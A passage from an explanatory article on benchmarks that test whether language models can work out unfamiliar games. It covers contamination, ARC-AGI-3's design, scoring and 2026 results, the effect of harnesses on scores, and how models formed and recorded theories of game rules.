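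An experimenter can separate the abilities by asking about them one at a time. Take the earlier misère tic-tac-toe position, with O to move:

```
O  O  .
X  O  X
.  X  X
```

The experimenter first asks the model which cells O may use, then what the board looks like after O plays in the top right corner, and then who has won. Finally, the model chooses O's move. If it correctly answers that O loses by completing the top row but then completes the row anyway, it has read the rules and simulated the game correctly but still chosen the move that wins ordinary tic-tac-toe.

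### Contamination

If a model's training text contains a test or something close to it, the model can answer from memory and appear to reason. This problem is called contamination, and researchers reduce the risk by renaming familiar games or creating new ones. *Boardwalk* (2025) tests whether language models can program 12 board games from their rules. It removes the games' names and includes obscure games that models are less likely to know.

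Renaming is easy and leaves the correct answers unchanged, but a renamed game may still be recognizable, as the disguised versions of tic-tac-toe show. Renaming can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Fan and colleagues rewrote their abstract games as stories, for example by turning the nodes of a graph into patients in a contact network. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 3 to 7 points, depending on the difficulty level. The original games were already new and abstract, so the drop was probably due to trouble with the new wording rather than the loss of a remembered answer.

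A new game may still resemble an old one, especially when a language model invents it. In a gg-bench game called Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Nobody may claim a square next to one already claimed, and a player who can't move loses. This is a version of Dawson's chess, a puzzle from the 1930s that mathematicians have studied at length. The first player can win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves. A model trained on text about mirroring strategies could play Isolation perfectly without working out a strategy from its rulebook.

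Verma and colleagues measured how similar the code of their games was and found no sign of wholesale copying. But they compared the games only with one another, so the measurement can't show whether one of them matches an old puzzle. A better check would be to search for known games with the same game tree, or to ask a model, before it plays, whether each rulebook resembles an existing game.

New games may also be familiar to later models, which can train on them after publication. Verma and colleagues therefore treat their benchmark as a process that can generate another set of games when needed. A new set may be easier or harder than the last, so older models must play it too for a fair comparison. Fan and colleagues generate a new secret state for each attempt, so there is no fixed answer to memorize. A model can still remember a good way of asking questions, such as halving the possibilities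 each time. That skill carries over to new games, so a test of adaptation need not exclude it.

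## Can agents discover rules and goals that nobody has stated?

GPT-4 was told that the knights and bishops had swapped places, and the players of gg-bench received a rulebook. An agent given no rules has to learn by acting, both what each action does and what its goal is. Ying, Collins and colleagues called for more tests of this kind in their 2025 proposal on novel games. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is one such test. The best score on it rose from half a percent to 100% in less than eight months.

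### 135 games without instructions

The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet started. In the two earlier versions, test-takers saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a small studio made 135 short games by hand for the new version. Anyone can play 25 of them, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition.

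On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game waits for the player to act. The designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The prompt tells a language model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain how.

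Each game has several levels, and reaching a new level is the only clear sign of success. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, with a 1 in 355 chance in the public game ls20. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, so a player who has understood the first level still has rules to find.

One success also leaves the goal uncertain. If a level ends when the player's block reaches a blue square in a corner, the goal could be to reach the blue square or to reach the corner. CoinRun agents faced the same ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level, but they never trained on a level that separated the two. A player of ARC-AGI-3 may get a level that separates the possible goals a minute later.

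The designers also checked that the games differ from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Ordinary and misère tic-tac-toe would be very close by this measure, as they would be by edit distance, because one program could search both and only swap the payoffs.

### Counting actions

Blind trial and error can solve many levels eventually, so the score depends on how many actions an agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the level score is

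S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

With h = 10 and a = 100, the agent scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. The cap limits how much an agent can score on one level by finding an exploit. (The paper's printed formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) Official tests stop the agent after 5h actions, so it scores at least 4% on any level it completes.

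Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the game's score is the weighted average. An agent that matches the baseline on three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 ≈ 47%.

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so playing the early levels fast doesn't make up for not completing the later ones. The overall score is the average over all games.

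Ten members of the public tried each game without practice, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values when there was an even number of people. It leaves out people who got stuck, so it is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs of the public games that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

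### From half a percent to 100%

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would have scored 6.7%, so the models rarely completed even the first level at that pace.

The table gives commercial models' scores on the 55 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between moves and condenses long conversations.

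| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2's 100% under 17 November. The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

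Many recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November, and Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September. Weakness at finding rules doesn't fully explain these low scores. On ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor with still pictures, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, yet Sonnet scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, which could account for part of the difference, but two models that are about equally good at finding a rule in given examples can evidently differ greatly in how well they find one through play.

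The competition has its own hidden games, and Faisal reports that the winning entries can run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. According to ARC Prize's announcement of its first milestone prize (2026), the lab's leading entry in June was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs also came first in a 2025 preview contest, with 12.58% on three hidden games. That entry was a network that learned which actions would change the picture and explored to find a winning combination.

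### Winning a level with a false theory

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, examines why the early models scored so low, using 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so they ran it in a separate mode that drew out more explanation.

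Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't use that knowledge to work out what to do. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another key pours or dips paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce the pattern in the corner.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones because of passing resemblances on the screen, though nobody had mentioned any other game. They took them for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun, and then used actions to test the rules of those games. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, which is about combinations of keys, for Breakout.

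The game ka59 has two characters and two targets. A click apparently switches control from one character to the other, which can look like one character jumping across the screen. Opus 4.7 concluded that clicking teleports the character. It still finished the first level in 37 actions, because that level could be completed despite the mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus now believed that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

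This resembles goal misgeneralization. Two explanations fitted everything Opus had seen, it settled on the wrong one, and a new level exposed the mistake. But the CoinRun agents' proxy goal was in their weights, so nothing they met during a test could change it. Opus formed its theory during play and kept it in its working text. Every click that didn't work as a teleport was evidence against the theory, and Opus could have dropped it at any point without further training.

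Opus's mistake in ka59 also concerned what an action does, at least at first. Its mistake in the game cn04 was closer to the CoinRun one. It correctly learned to rotate a shape and then place it, but it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which wasn't the goal. Even there, the goal it pursued was a guess about this one game. A tester could check whether the model was wrong only about the goal by telling it the goal, much as Ning and colleagues supplied the rules of their puzzles.

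Training still affects how readily a model gives up a theory. Opus and GPT-5.5 both scored under half a percent overall, but for nearly opposite reasons. Opus tended to commit early to a definite but wrong theory. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't settle on any. In the game ar25, it identified the central mirror effect, then went on to suggest Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

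### What the harness remembers

Two months later, OpenAI offered another explanation for part of the trouble. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, and had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only 42 pictures would fit. A player could easily have lost the messages about the first level by the time it reached a later one that required what it had learned there.

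OpenAI ran the same model, with unchanged weights, using two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarized old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. The public games are easier than the private ones, where the model had scored 7.78%, so the 38.3% isn't directly comparable to the private scores in the table.

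Other researchers got a much higher score with the same model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything they had seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99%. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which must have raised the scores somewhat.

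Such a score may not be entirely the model's, because people thought of having the harness tell the model to behave like a physicist, and they could also study the public games beforehand. The foundation had seen a harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another public game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness can contain its designers' understanding of certain games, which leaves the agent less to discover.

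Chollet distinguishes harnesses built for the benchmark from general settings that any customer can switch on. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings as long as testers report them and the cost. In September the foundation began publishing both kinds of score, with the Provider Adapter as the second.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Astra's lowest score with the adapter (96.7%) is far above its highest with the Standard harness (62.7%). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 96.7% came with reasoning effort set to none and the 62.7% with effort at maximum. It also objects to the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. With the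 Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

The formula squares efficiency, so an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games, and the gap between the harnesses could come from unfinished levels, wasted actions or both.

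The adapter result is the better evidence about whether Astra can discover rules. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so its 99.9% score with one harness shows that it can work out these games. The Standard harness also requires the model to decide on each turn what will matter later and write it down. The foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage that, and it's a reasonable thing to test. But the human players kept their train of thought from one key press to the next, so the adapter makes the model's situation more like theirs in this respect.

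Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### How Astra wrote down the rules

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient, even compared with a model that could finish the games.

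Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. In the game s5i5, it kept track of the coloured parts of a machine in a shorthand of its own:

- `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` records the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of the parts.
- `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` lists where to click for each operation.
- `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan, with the steps in order.

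Opus 4.7, by contrast, had the idea that it should click each target to fill it. This combines a guess about what a click does with a guess about what the player should achieve, so when the level doesn't end, it isn't clear which guess is wrong. Astra's notes separate the present state, the controls and the plan, which doesn't guarantee a correct theory but makes a false one easier to catch. For example, if a part has length 2 on the screen after a step that should have made it 3, Astra can see which entry to correct.

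Astra went further in another test, where it could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way. It added a second when it discovered combat, a third for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what the game showed. Astra extended its model whenever it discovered a new rule, whereas Opus had stretched an old theory to cover the second level of ka59. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do something similar to Astra with written rules and recorded games, but Astra had no written rules and had to gather its own evidence.

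Claude Opus 5 did this before Astra. In July, it translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the notes as vindication, but considers the main open question to be how robust the ability is.

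Good notes also don't prove that Astra's performance depended on them. Astra scored highest with the adapter, which preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read. To find out how much the written rules matter, an experimenter could alter one entry between turns, say by swapping the recorded positions of two controls, and see whether Astra clicks in the wrong place. The experimenter could also count how many wrong clicks Astra makes before it corrects the entry.

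### Asking for the world model directly

An agent can win the first level of ka59 with a false idea of the rules, and a test that scores only results would not detect the mistake. AutumnBench (2025) avoids this problem by separating exploration from testing. An agent first explores one of 43 small grid worlds, with no reward or goal. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, plan a route to a given state, or notice that the world's rules have changed. A player who believed that clicks cause teleporting would make wrong predictions in these tests, even if the belief had done no harm before. The 517 people who took part did better than the three leading models of the time. More computation helped the models in some worlds but made no difference in others.

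AutumnBench doesn't test whether agents can discover goals, because it gives them the goals. ARC-AGI-3 does test this, but a low score there doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the rules or the goal. The two designs complement each other, and it would be useful to know how agents from Astra's generation do on AutumnBench's prediction tasks.

AI GameStore (February 2026) tests models on 100 simplified games based on bestsellers from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. Its developers built the games with language models, and people checked the results. On most of the games, the best of seven models scored less than 10% of the human average. The models had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game's world works. These models date from early 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was half a percent, so their results are probably a poor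 guide to what models can do now.

People usually play a game better the tenth time than the first, but few of these tests measure whether agents improve with repeated play, which is a different skill from working out a new game once. ARC-AGI-3 lets an agent carry lessons from level to level, but allows only one attempt at each game. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested repeated play in July 2026 with Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game about exploring a wilderness, and found little learning. Results on repeated play depend even more on what the harness passes from one game to the next, since an agent that keeps nothing from its earlier games can't learn from them.

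### Is this a general ability to play video games?

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, argued in 2026 that AI lacks a general ability to play video games. This was hard to dispute at the start of that year, because leading language models could barely get through the opening levels of puzzles that untrained people solve in minutes. Other programs had mastered particular games, but only after long training.

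The later results count against the broadest form of the argument. Leading models now work out dozens of unfamiliar games without any training on those games, usually in fewer actions than people need. The success extends beyond one benchmark. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only the picture on the screen, and beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. The model also got through the first stages of Baba Is You, in which the player changes the rules by pushing around the blocks of words that state them.

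But in all of these games, a model can think for a minute before it presses a key without being penalized. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based by design, because its makers wanted to test reasoning and not reflexes. Many console games run in real time, in three dimensions, and require dozens of small movements a minute. A model that needs several seconds per action would lose most of these games, however well it understood them. Togelius's claim may therefore still hold for video games as a whole, though the reason is now less likely to be that models can't work out what a game is about.

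The best evidence would come from testing one model, with one general-purpose harness, on a large sample of new commercial games of every kind. Researchers would need to separate failures to learn the rules from failures to act in time. For example, a model might be hit by falling rocks because it has not learned what they do, or because it has learned to dodge them but reacts too late.

### What a perfect score leaves open

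ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, and it repeated this when Astra reached 99.9%. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format and deterministic mechanics, and that each has a fixed goal a player can reach, while real situations are messier and often have no defined end.

Determinism makes discovery much easier. If a key rotates an object once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so one careful experiment can establish a rule. If chance were involved, an agent would have to repeat the experiment and judge whether a surprising result came from bad luck or a wrong theory. The rules a player has learned also stay in force, and new mechanics arrive at the start of a level, when a player expects something new. An agent could play all 135 games perfectly and still be slow to notice if a familiar piece began to move differently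 halfway through, as the rook does in Samothrakis and colleagues' example.

It's also hard to say how unfamiliar the games were. The makers kept 110 of them private and gave those games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them, and suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the earlier benchmarks' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Training like that would make a model's success more like AdA's, whose test games were new combinations of familiar kinds of rules.

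Nobody outside the companies knows how much this contributed to the scores of late 2026. The foundation tries to test only systems that nobody has specially prepared for its games, but it can't inspect their training. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just using known ones.
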